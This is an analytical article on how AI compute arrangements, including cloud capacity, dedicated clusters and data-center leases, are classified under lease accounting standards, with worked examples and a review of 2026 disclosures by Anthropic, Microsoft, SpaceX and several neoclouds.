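Companies can get AI computing power through agreements with hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies) or specialized GPU clouds, or by placing hardware they own or lease in another company's data center, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). A product's name doesn't determine its accounting. A&O Shearman, for example, uses "GPU as a service" for both shared cloud capacity and dedicated machines, which can easily be accounted for differently.

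| Offer | Deciding clause | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| A model accessed through an API | The provider may process requests on any machines, together with other customers' requests | Service |
| Reserved capacity on a shared cloud | The provider may supply any chips of the agreed type and change them at will | Service |
| A managed training cluster | The lab decides which jobs run and when, and nobody else may use the machines | Lease |
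| Bare-metal servers for one customer | The lab has sole use of particular servers and chooses what software they run | Lease |
| A campus built to a lab's design | The lab has sole use and decides what runs; if the contract fixes the use, the lab's control of the design decides | Lease |

A customer's software uses an API to send requests to a model on the provider's machines. The customer decides what to ask and how often, much as a network services customer decides what data to send, but the provider decides which servers respond and what else they do. It is less clear who directs the servers' use if the provider sets them aside for one customer and must leave them idle when that customer sends no requests. That contract more closely resembles the one for the power plant that runs on the customer's orders.

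A lab that reserves capacity may make all four kinds of decision in the table above. The contract is still not a lease if the provider has a substantive right to swap the machines for others, because the lab's decisions then don't apply to any particular machines. If the lab has to presume that the right is not substantive, its control over the work will usually make the contract a lease.

On a managed training cluster, the operator installs the software and keeps the machines running while the lab submits jobs. PwC's *US GAAP*, a guide for drug companies, covers a similar case in which a customer's frequent purchase orders determine whether and when a manufacturer's production line runs. PwC considers that contract likely to contain a lease. The result would change if the operator promised only a set amount of processing each month and chose the schedule and the servers itself.

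The bare-metal contract is nearly the same as the standards' example of a single identified server. In BDO's hosting example, the bank directs the use of its dedicated servers because it decides which software to load and what data to transmit, even though the hosting company monitors them. Deloitte similarly finds a lease in a hospital's cloud contract that requires one dedicated server to protect patients' privacy. The hospital decides when and how to use the server, and the provider follows its instructions. A lab that brings its own servers can instead be leasing the space. BDO finds such a lease where a software company puts its equipment in a caged area of a shared data center and the data center's owner can't move the equipment.

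Whether the lab designed the campus usually doesn't affect whether it has a lease. BDO describes a logistics company that builds a warehouse to process returned phones for one telecommunications company. The telecommunications company specifies only the general area, but it has a lease because the warehouse operates only when it sends phones there. A lab that decides what runs on its campus has a lease for the same reason. The design would matter if the contract fixed the use, for example by requiring the campus to run one model at a constant rate for the whole term. To have a lease, the lab would then need to have made the important design choices, probably including the chips, the network and the layout. Asking for a 150-megawatt site with 50,000 chips would hardly be enough.

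### Protective rights

Almost every supplier limits what customers may do with its machines. Under both standards, terms that protect the supplier's assets or staff, or help it comply with the law, are protective rights. They normally define the scope of the customer's use, and the accountant then asks who makes the decisions within that scope. If a contract limits a truck's mileage, the accountant considers only the benefits of driving up to that limit, so the miles beyond it don't reduce the customer's share.

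Acceptable-use terms are usually protective rights. A ban on writing malware is like the ban on carrying explosives in the IFRS Foundation's example of leased rail cars. BDO applies the idea quite broadly and counts as protective a clause that lets a pizzeria use its drinks dispensers only with the supplier's syrup. A lab required to use a cluster only for AI training would therefore probably still have a lease, because it could decide which models to train and when.

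Neither standard covers contracts in which customer and supplier must agree on how to use an asset, as they must when a clause requires the operator's approval for every job. Deloitte thinks it may be reasonable to find no lease, but only if both must consent to all the decisions that most affect the benefits from using the asset. The operator's freedom to refuse also matters. In BDO's example of a leased copier, the customer needs the supplier's approval to move the machine to another office, but the supplier can't withhold it unreasonably, so BDO calls the supplier's right protective. A right to reject a training run only for breaking agreed security rules is similar. But an operator that can reject any run because it dislikes the project shares control over what the cluster produces.

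Security monitoring does not take decisions away from the lab. The standards even list a duty to tell the supplier about changes in use as an example of a protective right. Monitoring affects control only if the operator can use the findings to stop or change the lab's work, in which case the accountant has to examine that power.

A fixed power cap of 130 megawatts for the hall restricts how much the lab can use, like a mileage limit on a truck. But if the operator may reduce the hall's power whenever another customer needs more, the operator makes some of the decisions about when the chips run and how much they do.

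The FASB discussed a comparable problem in 2017 with pipeline branches that each serve one customer. Deloitte reports that the owner of the most common type can change the pressure in the branch or store its own gas there to manage the wider system. The board agreed that such contracts do not contain a lease if the owner's rights are significant enough, even though the customer decides when to take gas and how much. If the customer can close a valve and use the branch independently, the customer has a lease. An operator's power to reduce a cluster's electricity for its own commercial reasons resembles control of the pressure in the branch, but a power to reduce it only to prevent a fire or comply with a grid emergency order looks protective.

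Whether the operator's right to suspend the lab's access prevents a lease depends on when the operator can use it. In the standards' rail car example, the supplier can take the cars back if the customer defaults, and the contract is still a lease. A right to suspend access for unpaid bills, a serious security breach or a court order shouldn't prevent a lease either. None of the standards' examples covers a right to suspend work at any time without a reason. On a literal reading, that right lets the operator decide whether the machines produce anything, which is one of the decisions that count towards control. But an operator that loses its rent during a suspension and can't use the machines for anyone else has gained little control over their use. The argument that the contract is a service is much stronger if the operator can stop the lab's job to run somebody else's.

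Restrictions can also leave no decisions to make, in which case Deloitte treats the use as fixed and applies the fallback. If a contract allowed only one specified model on a fixed schedule, the lab would have a lease only if it ran the servers itself or had designed the cluster.

### If the lab schedules the jobs and the operator controls the hardware

The hardest of these cases is a managed cluster on which the lab schedules every job but the operator controls the hardware, the network and the firmware (the built-in software that governs how each machine runs). Suppose the contract specifies the machines and allows only the lab to use them.

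Someone arguing that the contract is for a service would begin with the standards' network example. As here, one customer has dedicated servers and supplies all the data. The supplier in the example configures the servers and determines their speed. In the cluster, the operator decides which servers work on each job, how they connect and how many to hold in reserve. It can also use the firmware to slow the chips or switch off some of their functions. These powers may determine how much work the cluster can do and even what kinds, so it seems wrong to call them all maintenance. Examining each server separately, as Deloitte recommends, would also support the argument, because the lab can't say what any particular server will do tomorrow.

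The argument for a lease relies on a comparison with the power plant that runs on the customer's orders. The operator controls the hardware, but that control produces nothing of value until the lab submits a job, and the operator can't fill the idle time with other work. The lab can switch from training to running finished models, or shut everything down, without amending the contract. The customer for network services had no comparable choice because it had fixed the service level in advance. On this argument, the operator's choices about firmware and connections would resemble the limousine driver's choice of route.

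The lab's decisions also have larger effects than the operator's, which favors classifying the arrangement as a lease. If the operator's settings made every chip 5% slower, the lab would lose about $20 million worth of use a year, whereas the lab can decide to leave the full $400 million worth idle. Deloitte similarly suggests that operating rights are likely to affect an asset's cash flows less than decisions about its purpose do.

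The argument for a lease is stronger if the servers are interchangeable and work together on the lab's jobs. Choosing one server over another then makes little difference to what the lab gets, unlike in the network example, where the supplier could assign the same server to storage or to transporting data. The argument for a service would regain much of its strength if the operator could choose how to divide the machines among different functions, or use its control of the network to manage a larger cloud for other customers. The operator would also be deciding what the cluster produces if it had the right to change the firmware to block whole classes of the lab's work for reasons unrelated to safety, law or the condition of the hardware.

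## Lease term, start date and the line between operating and finance leases

If the contract for the example cluster is a lease, the lab has to record it. The amount depends on which payments belong to the lease, how long it lasts and when the chips arrive. Under US rules the lab must also classify the lease as operating or finance. These steps leave a lot of room for judgment.

### Separating the chips from the services

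An operator's fee may cover maintenance, staff and electricity as well as chips. Under both standards, the lab divides the fixed part of the fee between the lease and the services in proportion to what each would cost alone. Only the lease portion goes on the balance sheet. The operator's property taxes and insurance get no separate share, because they provide the lab with no additional good or service. If the lab pays for electricity by the meter, it records the bill as an expense when it uses the power.

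Both standards also let a customer skip this division and treat the whole fixed fee as lease payments. That saves work, but it increases the liability and can change the class of the lease under US rules.

### How long the lease lasts

The lease term includes the period during which the customer can't cancel. Deloitte's *Commencement Date, Lease Term, and Purchase Options* explains that a renewal period counts only if the customer is "reasonably certain" to renew, which accountants treat as a high threshold. To judge this, accountants consider the contract, the asset, the market and the customer's business. A low renewal rent or a shortage of other clusters would make the customer more likely to renew, while the prospect of much faster chips would make renewal less likely. Deloitte says that it is harder to be reasonably certain when the renewal date is further off, and that the customer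 and supplier may disagree about whether renewal meets the threshold.

If only the operator can end a five-year contract early, the lab still reports a five-year lease. That term makes sense for measuring debt, since the lab can't get out of the payments, but it overstates how long the lab can count on having the chips.

If each party can leave without the other's permission and with no more than an insignificant penalty, the contract is enforceable only to the end of the notice period. A 90-day notice clause like the one in SpaceX's computing contracts could therefore reduce a contract of several years to a three-month lease. Customers may leave leases of 12 months or less off the balance sheet, so a lab could use a cluster for years under such a contract and report only a running cost. Customers lose this exemption under US rules if they are reasonably certain to buy the asset, and under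 IFRS 16 if the lease contains any purchase option.

However, "penalty" has a broad meaning here, which according to Deloitte includes lost income, relocation costs and the difficulty of finding a replacement. A lab that would have to shut down its main product on leaving the cluster faces a large penalty even if the contract sets no exit fee. The contract then stays enforceable beyond the notice period, and the accountant must decide whether the lab is reasonably certain to stay. The same clause could produce a three-month lease for a lab with spare capacity elsewhere and a three-year lease for a lab without it.

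### When the lease begins

A lease begins on the day the supplier makes the asset available, even if the contract gives a different start date. In Deloitte's example, an office tenant gets access in January to fit out the space but pays no rent until June, and its lease begins in January. Likewise, if the lab gets access to its racks in January to install its own equipment, its lease begins then, even if it doesn't start training until summer.

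A contract for many machines can have several start dates. If the 50,000 chips arrive in five batches, the lab has a separate start date for each batch.

The customer also measures and classifies the lease on the start date. Under the older US standard, it did both when the parties signed the lease. The difference matters for data centers because interest rates, chip prices and estimates of an asset's life may change in the years that can pass between signing and delivery.

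### The five US criteria

Under ASC 842, a customer has a finance lease if any one of these is true:

- The customer will own the asset by the end of the lease.
- The customer has an option to buy the asset and is reasonably certain to use it.
- The lease covers the major part of the asset's remaining economic life.
- The present value of the payments, plus any residual value that the customer guarantees, is at least substantially all of the asset's fair value.
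- The asset is so specialized that the supplier is not expected to have another use for it afterwards.

The FASB no longer requires fixed percentages, but its guidance accepts the old FAS 13 thresholds of 75% of the asset's life and 90% of its value as one reasonable approach, and they are still customary. The life criterion doesn't apply to a lease that begins near the end of an asset's life, usually in the last quarter. A one-year lease of five-year-old chips can therefore be an operating lease even if the chips are worthless afterwards. Standard AI chips are unlikely to meet the last criterion because other customers can use them, but chips designed around one lab's models might.

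One version of the example contract is an operating lease, and another is a finance lease. In both, the chips are worth $2 billion and last six years, the lab pays at the end of each year, and the discount rate is 8%.

| | Five years at $450 million | Four years at $500 million |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the chips' life | 83% | 67% |
| Present value of the payments | $1.80 billion | $1.66 billion |
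| Share of the chips' value | 89.8% | 82.8% |
| US class | Finance lease | Operating lease, if no other criterion is met |
| First-year cost, US rules | $503 million | $500 million |
| First-year cost, IFRS 16 | $503 million | $547 million |

In both versions the lab chooses the models, schedules the jobs and can leave the chips idle. The five-year version gives it the chips for one more year but no more power over them. A lab reporting under IFRS would account for both contracts the same way, because IFRS 16 has no operating leases for customers.

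Small changes can alter the US classification. The five-year contract is a finance lease only because of its length, since its payments fall just short of 90% of the chips' value. If the lab expected the chips to last seven years, as Kohli and colleagues estimate, the contract would cover 71% of their life and be an operating lease. The four-year contract would be a finance lease if the chips lasted only four years. Companies do revise such estimates. Microsoft raised the estimated life of its servers from four years to six in July 2022, according to a filing quoted by Hudson Labs.

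Adding services can also change a lease's class. Suppose the lab pays a fixed $50 million a year for maintenance on top of the $500 million a year for four years, and chooses not to account for the maintenance separately. The present value of its payments rises to $1.82 billion, or 91% of the chips' value, so it has a finance lease. Staggered deliveries can result in both classes of lease under one contract. If the batches arrive over a year but all the leases end on the same day, the first batch might have a five-year finance lease and the last a four-year operating lease.

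The vehicle that supplies the chips also classifies the lease. If it makes the same estimates as the lab, then under US rules it takes the chips off its balance sheet in the five-year version and records a right to collect money instead. In the four-year version, it keeps the chips as equipment, while the lab records a right to use them. Anyone measuring computing power by adding up the two companies' assets would count much of the cluster twice in that version.

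### Guarantees of what the chips will be worth

A supplier may want the customer to guarantee part of the asset's value at the end of the lease. Under US rules, the customer counts the full guarantee when it classifies the lease, however unlikely it is to owe anything, but counts only the amount it will probably owe when it measures its liability.

Suppose the lab in the four-year version guarantees that the chips will be worth at least $200 million at the end. The guarantee has a present value of $147 million, which brings the total to 90.2% of the chips' value and makes the contract a finance lease. But if the lab expects to owe nothing under the guarantee, its liability stays at $1.66 billion.

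Under IFRS 16, the liability includes whatever the customer expects to pay under the guarantee. Suppose the lab sees a 60% chance that the chips will fetch at least $200 million, and a 40% chance that they will fetch $100 million and the lab will have to pay the $100 million shortfall. A US lab records nothing for the guarantee because it probably won't have to pay. A lab that follows IFRS 16 and uses a weighted average of the outcomes adds $40 million before discounting. But IFRS 16 doesn't prescribe a formula, and a lab that used the single most likely outcome would also add nothing.

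Guarantees have become more important as leases have become shorter. GlobeSt (2026) reports that data-center leases traditionally ran for 10 to 15 years, but the largest technology companies now negotiate shorter ones with renewal options, to match the life of the equipment. Lenders want more years of certain income than a short lease provides, so the tenant promises to pay the landlord if it doesn't renew. Meta's four-year leases at its Hyperion campus come with such a guarantee. According to Bisnow, the rating agency Moody's found that companies often don't have to report either the possible renewal or the guarantee, although they will pay a similar sum whether or not they renew.

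This can happen because the accountant tests the two payments separately. If a tenant is 60% likely to renew, renewal is not reasonably certain, so the later rent doesn't count. The tenant is 40% likely to leave and owe money under the guarantee, so that payment isn't probable and doesn't count either. The tenant therefore records neither payment, even if it is sure to make one of them.

Deloitte's guidance on penalties limits this result. If leaving would cost the tenant enough, that cost can make renewal reasonably certain, and the tenant must then include the later rent. This argument is convincing for a fixed exit fee but weaker for a residual value guarantee, because a tenant that leaves owes nothing if the building has kept its value.

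### Microsoft's longer-lived buildings

On its July 2026 earnings call, Microsoft (2026) announced that it was extending the estimated life of its data centers and offices from 15 years to 25, based on its operating history and expected use. The change took effect that month, at the start of Microsoft's 2027 financial year, and moved billions of dollars of future leases out of its reported capital spending.

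A 12-year lease covers 80% of a 15-year life but only 48% of a 25-year life. At the customary 75% threshold, a lease had to run for 11.25 years to meet the life criterion under the old estimate, and has to run for 18.75 years under the new one. Customers classify a lease when it begins, so the new estimate can also affect buildings that Microsoft had agreed to lease before the change, if those leases had not yet begun.

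Microsoft counts finance leases, but not operating leases, in its capital spending. It therefore lowered its forecast for calendar 2026 from roughly $190 billion, the April figure reported by BTW Media, to about $175 billion, and said its investment plans were otherwise unchanged. By October the forecast was $170 billion, according to The Straits Times' *Microsoft beats expectations fuelled by Azure cloud business* (2026).

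Even with the longer life, a long lease can still be a finance lease under the present value test. Microsoft used an average discount rate of 4.2% for its finance leases in its June 2025 accounts. At that rate, 12 yearly payments of 10% of a building's value have a present value of about 93% of the building's value, so the lease would still be a finance lease. With yearly payments of 9%, the present value falls to about 83%, and the lease would become an operating lease.

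### Leases that have not begun

A signed lease normally stays off the balance sheet until the supplier makes the asset available. Until then, the customer discloses the future payments in its notes. In February, Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Moody's flags $662 billion risk at the heart of the data center* that Moody's had counted $662 billion of data-center leases not yet begun at Amazon, Meta, Alphabet, Microsoft and Oracle. In August, Reuters counted $1.09 trillion at the same five companies, in an article The Spokesman-Review ran as *AI data-center race builds $1 trillion lease burden for Big Tech* (2026).

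Later filings raise the total to $1,304 billion, according to Sean's blog post *Leases Not Yet Commenced* (November 22, 2026). HeadTopics' *Tech Giants Face $3.2 Trillion Off-Balance-Sheet Debt for AI Data Centers* (2026) gives the amount for every company except Microsoft. The table's figure for Microsoft is Sean's total minus those amounts.

| Company | Reuters count, August 2026 | Latest filings, November 2026 |
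|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | $329.1 billion | About $365 billion |
| Meta | $279.0 billion | $355.7 billion |
| Oracle | $260.0 billion | $288.0 billion |
| Amazon | $137.2 billion | $164.9 billion |
| Alphabet | $85.2 billion | $130.5 billion |
| Total | $1,090 billion | About $1,304 billion |

Meta's total has nearly doubled since the end of March, when it was $182.88 billion, according to the company's *Commitments and Contingencies* note. Microsoft's was only $92.7 billion in June 2025. BTW Media cautions that the rise in Microsoft's balance doesn't equal the value of the leases it signed in that time, because leases leave the total when they begin and the company doesn't publish the amounts added and removed.

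These totals also add up future payments without discounting them, so they aren't equivalent to debt, which is recorded at present value. Oracle's leases generally run for 15 to 19 years, according to The Spokesman-Review. At the 8% rate in the example, 15 equal yearly payments are worth only 57% of their sum on the day the lease begins, and less before then. The rating agency S&P still included Oracle's $260 billion of commitments in its forecast of the company's adjusted debt.

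The totals are also a poor measure of computing power. Most of the money is for data centers, and a tenant may still have to buy the chips. Amazon's figure comes from a lease portfolio that also includes warehouses, offices, aircraft and vehicles. Some of Microsoft's leases depend on conditions that may not be met, as BTW Media notes, and the company doesn't say how much power the buildings will have. The start dates are more useful to a regulator tracking who will hold future capacity. Sean reports that Oracle's leases will begin by its 2029 financial year, Microsoft's by its 2034 financial year and Meta's by 2036.

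### Owning a building before it is finished

A customer may have to record a building well before its lease begins. Deloitte explains that under US rules, a customer that controls a building during construction is its "deemed owner", even if a landlord holds the title.

ASC 842 lists several situations in which a customer has this control. In one, the customer can take over the unfinished building at any time, for example by paying the landlord. In another, the landlord can claim payment for work done so far and has no alternative use for the building. A customer that owns the land can also be the deemed owner, unless it first leases the land to the landlord for substantially all of the building's economic life.

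Suppose a landlord builds a hall on its own land for the lab, and the lab must pay for the work to date plus a reasonable profit if it cancels during construction. This obligation alone doesn't make the lab the owner, because the landlord could finish the hall and rent it to somebody else. If the contract forbids that, or if refitting the hall for another tenant would be too expensive, the lab probably has to record the hall as its own during construction and the landlord's spending as a debt.

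The older US rules looked instead at who bore the risks of construction. A tenant that agreed to cover most cost overruns could become the accounting owner even if it had no right to take over the building. Under ASC 842, such a promise alone doesn't make the tenant the owner. IFRS 16 also treats a customer as having owned an asset if it controlled the asset before the lease, but has no equivalent list of situations.

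When the hall is finished, the lab has to determine whether it has sold the building to the landlord and leased it back. Under US rules there is no sale if the new lease is a finance lease. A 20-year lease would be a finance lease because it covers 80% of the building's 25-year life, so the hall and the debt would stay in the lab's accounts. With a 12-year lease, the lab could remove both if the transaction met the other conditions for a sale, including limits on any right to buy the building back. It would then record an operating lease and keep using the hall as before.

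## How AI companies and their suppliers have classified their contracts

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, rents most of its computing power. It disclosed many of the terms when it prepared to sell shares to the public. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed with the SEC on October 26, divides its obligations into leases and purchase commitments, which are promises to buy goods or services later. Purchase commitments normally stay off the balance sheet until the supplier delivers.

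*Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that the least Anthropic had promised to spend under its purchase commitments was about $265.6 billion on June 30, 2026, up from $54.6 billion six months earlier. Its obligations under leases that had not yet begun rose from about $50.2 billion to $321.4 billion over the same six months. Anthropic spent only $482 million on its own property and equipment in that period.

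Anthropic left the table of contractual obligations blank in its October filing and filled it in a week later, in *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026) puts the total at $895.4 billion, but gives purchase commitments as $313.8 billion in one place and $320 billion in another. With either figure, leases make up nearly two-thirds of the total. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that the total was $900.9 billion by November 10. Of that, $70.7 billion falls due by September 2027, and some payments continue until 2045.

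Anthropic also changed the table's headings between its first confidential draft and the public version. National Law Review found that the draft listed real estate leases and infrastructure equipment leases separately, while the public table lists operating leases and finance leases. The new headings may be more useful to investors, but the old ones would have been better for measuring computing power because they separated chips from buildings.

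### The same chips, leased from Broadcom and bought as a service from Google

Anthropic gets TPU chips, which Google and Broadcom developed together, through both leases and purchase commitments. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), it has five-year equipment leases with Broadcom for TPU capacity, with rent of about $161.2 billion excluding interest. Its purchase commitments require it to spend at least $114.5 billion with Google between April 2026 and July 2033, at least $110 billion with Amazon, and at least $44.9 billion with Microsoft.

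The duty to pay can't explain why the contracts have different labels. Anthropic can end the Broadcom leases only if there is a default, and the Google contract only if Google commits a material breach and fails to fix it. Anthropic owes Google the minimum even if it uses nothing.

The arrangements for running the chips offer a better explanation. According to Global Data Center Hub, Anthropic's newer approach, which it calls Anthropic Direct, is to lease chips itself and place them in dedicated facilities that other companies operate on its behalf. These are particular machines, and the companies operating them work for Anthropic. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute* describes how a financing vehicle bought at least some of the racks to lease them to Anthropic, so the owner is unlikely to have other racks to offer instead. Anthropic therefore seems to pass both the identified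 asset test and the control test.

Google runs its own cloud and has many other users for its TPUs. If it is allowed to move Anthropic's work around a large pool of machines and gains from doing so, the contract has no identified asset and Anthropic has bought a service. But if Google has set aside particular racks that it can't use for anybody else, the contract probably contains a lease, whatever the parties call it. If the whole $114.5 billion were rent for identified machines, available from the first day and paid for evenly, Anthropic would have started with a liability of about $87 billion at the 8% discount rate used for the example cluster, compared with none under a service contract.

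Anthropic's engineers may notice little difference between capacity that the company leases and capacity that it doesn't. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes software that Anthropic built to choose which workloads run on which chips across all its cloud providers. Anthropic can thus decide what to run and when, even on capacity that it doesn't lease. But it may lack a claim to any particular machine. It warns investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which develop competing models, could put their own computing needs first. The warning concerns a business risk, not a contract term, but it describes the position of a customer whose supplier still controls the machines.

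The equipment leases could be operating or finance leases, depending partly on whether Anthropic expects the chips to last six years or seven. The phrase "excluding interest" fits a finance lease, for which the customer reports interest separately, but the phrase could equally describe how the parties calculate the rent.

Broadcom's financing makes the arrangement look even more like a purchase on credit. Broadcom has agreed to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion, which could cover about a third of a $125.2 billion lease commitment, according to KSL's *Exclusive-Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*. That commitment is presumably part of the $161.2 billion. Some defaults could make a large part of the rent due at once. These terms give Broadcom a strong interest in how Anthropic's business performs, without giving Anthropic more say over the chips.

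### Purchases that might contain leases

The terms of some of Anthropic's other contracts suggest that they cover particular machines. Lambda, a neocloud, is to supply about $41.3 billion of Nvidia capacity into 2034. Tom's Hardware reports that either side can cancel $34.9 billion of this if Lambda doesn't secure the lease on a facility in time. The parties evidently have a particular building in mind, so the contract may specify it implicitly, as in Deloitte's example of the health care provider.

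Nscale, another neocloud, has agreed to provide up to $44.6 billion of capacity on one model of Nvidia system, and it can bill Anthropic only for capacity that it has delivered and Anthropic has accepted. The acceptance requirement suggests that Anthropic inspects something definite, but it doesn't settle whether Nscale may later replace those systems for its own convenience. Anthropic can also cancel parts of its Microsoft contract if Microsoft fails to deliver them. That makes the contract sound more like reserved blocks of machines than metered cloud use, though an accountant would still need to see the substitution clause.

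A single cluster can also create both lease obligations and purchase commitments. Under Anthropic Direct, the chips and the hall may each be leased while the company that maintains them sells a service. In that case, a full total would include both the lease payments for the chips and hall and the purchase commitments for staff and maintenance.

Electricity supply raises the same issue. Global Data Center Hub reports that some of Anthropic's power and data center arrangements run for 20 years, with payments that rise every year and no cap on the fuel costs passed on to Anthropic. Some planned sites will have their own gas-fired generators. If a generator serves one site and runs only when Anthropic wants power, it resembles the standards' example of a power plant that counts as leased because the customer tells it when to run. Fuel charges that vary with use would stay out of the lease liability,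 even though they might be a large part of what Anthropic pays.

Anthropic's building leases are easier to classify. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, reports that TeraWulf, a former cryptocurrency miner, recorded a 20-year lease with Anthropic in a July filing, for roughly 401 megawatts at a campus in Kentucky. TeraWulf will deliver the space during 2027 and 2028, enough for very roughly 130,000 to 170,000 chips like those in the example cluster. TeraWulf can't supply this space from another site, and Anthropic can choose which machines to install and what they do. Both companies should therefore report a lease, though they may disagree about its class. It is a finance lease if the buildings last 25 years, but could be an operating lease if they last 30.

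### SpaceX's cloud services and the "180 day lease"

SpaceX, the rocket company, also develops AI models and rents out computing capacity. It disclosed in its prospectus a cloud services agreement with Anthropic at $1.25 billion a month for capacity across two clusters until May 2029, according to Cape Fear Advisors. Later agreements enlarged the deal to up to $120.5 billion, according to Tom's Hardware, with payments of about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered everything, which it expected to do in December 2026. Either side can cancel on 90 days' notice after initial periods that end in January and March 2027. SpaceX has a similar cloud services contract with Google, which is priced by the month into 2029 and can also be cancelled on 90 days' notice.

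Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, has called the Anthropic contract a "180 day lease". Under the accounting rules, the supply of the same machines cannot be both a lease and "cloud services". "Lease" is the better term if Anthropic has sole use of both clusters and decides what they run, while "cloud services" is better if SpaceX keeps part of the clusters for itself and may move Anthropic between machines. SpaceX could plausibly gain from moving customers between machines because it has its own models to train.

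Whether the contract is labeled a lease or a service may not matter for Anthropic's balance sheet, because a 180-day lease is short enough to stay off it, as a service would. US rules would require Anthropic to disclose the cost of short leases in its notes, but that is a small difference.

Anthropic has to pay far less than the headline figure of $120.5 billion. If it gave notice on the earliest possible dates, its use of the last of the capacity would end around June 30, 2027. Seven months at the full rate, from December to June, would cost about $22 billion.

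The contract could still be a long lease, because lost business counts as a penalty for leaving. Anthropic told investors that customer demand for its models has consistently exceeded its computing power. Giving up capacity worth $3.1 billion a month might therefore be so costly that Anthropic is reasonably certain to stay. If the term ran from January 2027 to May 2029 and the whole fee were rent for identified machines, the lease liability, discounted at 8%, would be about $82 billion.

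Google would have more trouble making that argument, since it designs its own chips and runs one of the largest clouds. So the same notice clause could produce a short lease for Google and a long one for Anthropic, even if they had identical contracts for neighboring racks. SpaceX could still take the machines back from either company after 90 days.

### Capacity that neoclouds dedicate to Microsoft and Meta

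Neoclouds usually describe their largest contracts as cloud services, including those that reserve a site's machines for one customer. Nebius announced in September 2025 that it would provide Microsoft with dedicated capacity at a new data center in Vineland, New Jersey, for about $17.4 billion through 2031. It called the product GPU services. Two months later IREN, a bitcoin miner that had moved into AI, agreed to supply Microsoft with Nvidia chips at its own campus in Childress, Texas, for about $9.7 billion over five years. It called this an AI cloud contract. CoreWeave's September 2025 order from Meta was worth up to $14.2 billion through December 2031.

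A contract for dedicated machines at a named site has much in common with the bare-metal contracts that the standards treat as leases, whatever the product is called. The customer probably decides what the machines run, and the supplier can hardly replace a whole site. A company arguing that the contract is a service would have to point to details such as the supplier's real freedom to exchange individual servers or its control over how the cluster divides up its work.

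Suppliers have a lot to lose if a long contract turns out to be a lease. CoreWeave depreciates its servers over six years, so it would normally have to treat a five-year lease of new ones as a sale and take them off its balance sheet. It would then record its revenue partly as an immediate sale and partly as interest, instead of as a steady monthly fee. CoreWeave instead keeps its servers on its books as its own equipment. It also reported $15.1 billion of "remaining performance obligations" at the end of 2024, a measure from the accounting standard on revenue, not the one on leases.

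That measure doesn't quite prove that CoreWeave's contracts contain no leases, because US rules let a supplier combine a lease with the accompanying services and report both as service revenue under the revenue standard. The supplier may do so if the lease alone would be an operating lease, if it provides the lease and the services over the same period and in the same pattern, and if the services are the predominant part of the deal. Suppliers have no such option under IFRS 16.

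The last condition is hard to meet for AI hardware. In the example cluster, the chips rent for $400 million a year. Electricity for a 130-megawatt hall running all year would cost about $68 million at an assumed price of $60 per megawatt-hour. Staff, maintenance and software would have to be worth several times as much as the electricity for the services to outweigh the chips. A neocloud that rents out bare machines and reports only service revenue is therefore more likely to have concluded that its contracts contain no lease than that they meet this condition.

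As customers, Microsoft and Meta have to do their own analysis of how to classify these contracts. Meta has told investors to expect rising costs for third-party cloud capacity, which is how a company would describe services. Microsoft publishes totals for its operating and finance leases but doesn't disclose how it classifies each supplier's contract, so an outsider can't match the contract that Nebius calls GPU services with a line in Microsoft's accounts.

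The table compares these contracts. "Unclear" in the third column means the published terms described above don't show whether the customer has the machines to itself.

| Contract | Asset | Sole use? | Term | Early exit | Label | Unresolved point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom and Anthropic | TPU racks in dedicated facilities | Yes | Five years | Only on default | Both: equipment lease | Operating or finance lease |
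| Google and Anthropic | TPUs | Unclear | April 2026 to July 2033 | Only for Google's breach | Customer: purchase commitment; supplier: cloud | Google's right to substitute |
| Amazon and Anthropic | Amazon's cloud, including its Trainium chips | Unclear | May 2026 to April 2036 | Only for Amazon's breach | Customer: purchase commitment; supplier: cloud | Split of spending by chip |
| Microsoft and Anthropic | Nvidia chips | Unclear | November 2026 to May 2033 | Microsoft's breach or failure to deliver | Customer: purchase commitment; supplier: cloud | Whether each block consists of particular machines |
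| SpaceX and Anthropic | Nvidia chips | Unclear | Into 2029 | 90 days' notice from early 2027 | Supplier: cloud services | Number of chips reserved |
| SpaceX and Google | AI computing capacity | Unclear | Into 2029 | 90 days' notice | Supplier: cloud services | Number of chips reserved |
| TeraWulf and Anthropic | 401 megawatts of data center space | Yes | 20 years | Unclear | Supplier: lease | Operating or finance lease |
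| Nebius and Microsoft | Chips in Vineland | Yes | Through 2031 | Failure to deliver | Supplier: GPU services | Microsoft's classification |
| IREN and Microsoft | Chips in Childress | Probably | Five years | Failure to deliver | Supplier: AI cloud | Microsoft's classification |
| CoreWeave and Meta | AI computing capacity | Unclear | Through 2031 | Unclear | Customer: probably cloud costs; supplier: cloud services | Whether the order names a site |

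### When the two sides report differently

Similar contracts receive different labels. Nebius reserves chips at one site for Microsoft under a contract labeled a service, while Broadcom's partners reserve chips for Anthropic under one labeled a lease. Both customers have committed to about five years of exclusive use. Nebius also runs the data center, whereas Anthropic hires its own operators, but as with the chauffeured limousine, that difference alone shouldn't change the label. Unless Nebius has important rights over how the machines are used, the two contracts should have the same label.

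The two parties to a contract can also disagree without either breaking a rule, as the hosting company and the bank did over the right to substitute. The supplier may also combine the lease with services, which doesn't affect the customer's accounts, or the two parties may expect the chips to last for different lengths of time.

Such disagreements distort any count of chips based on company accounts. If Microsoft treated a five-year contract as a finance lease and its supplier treated it as a service, both balance sheets would include the value of the same machines. In the opposite case, the supplier would remove the machines from its balance sheet as sold and the customer would report a service, so neither balance sheet would include them. This should be rarer, given the presumption against substitution rights, but the customer might still conclude that it doesn't direct the machines' use.

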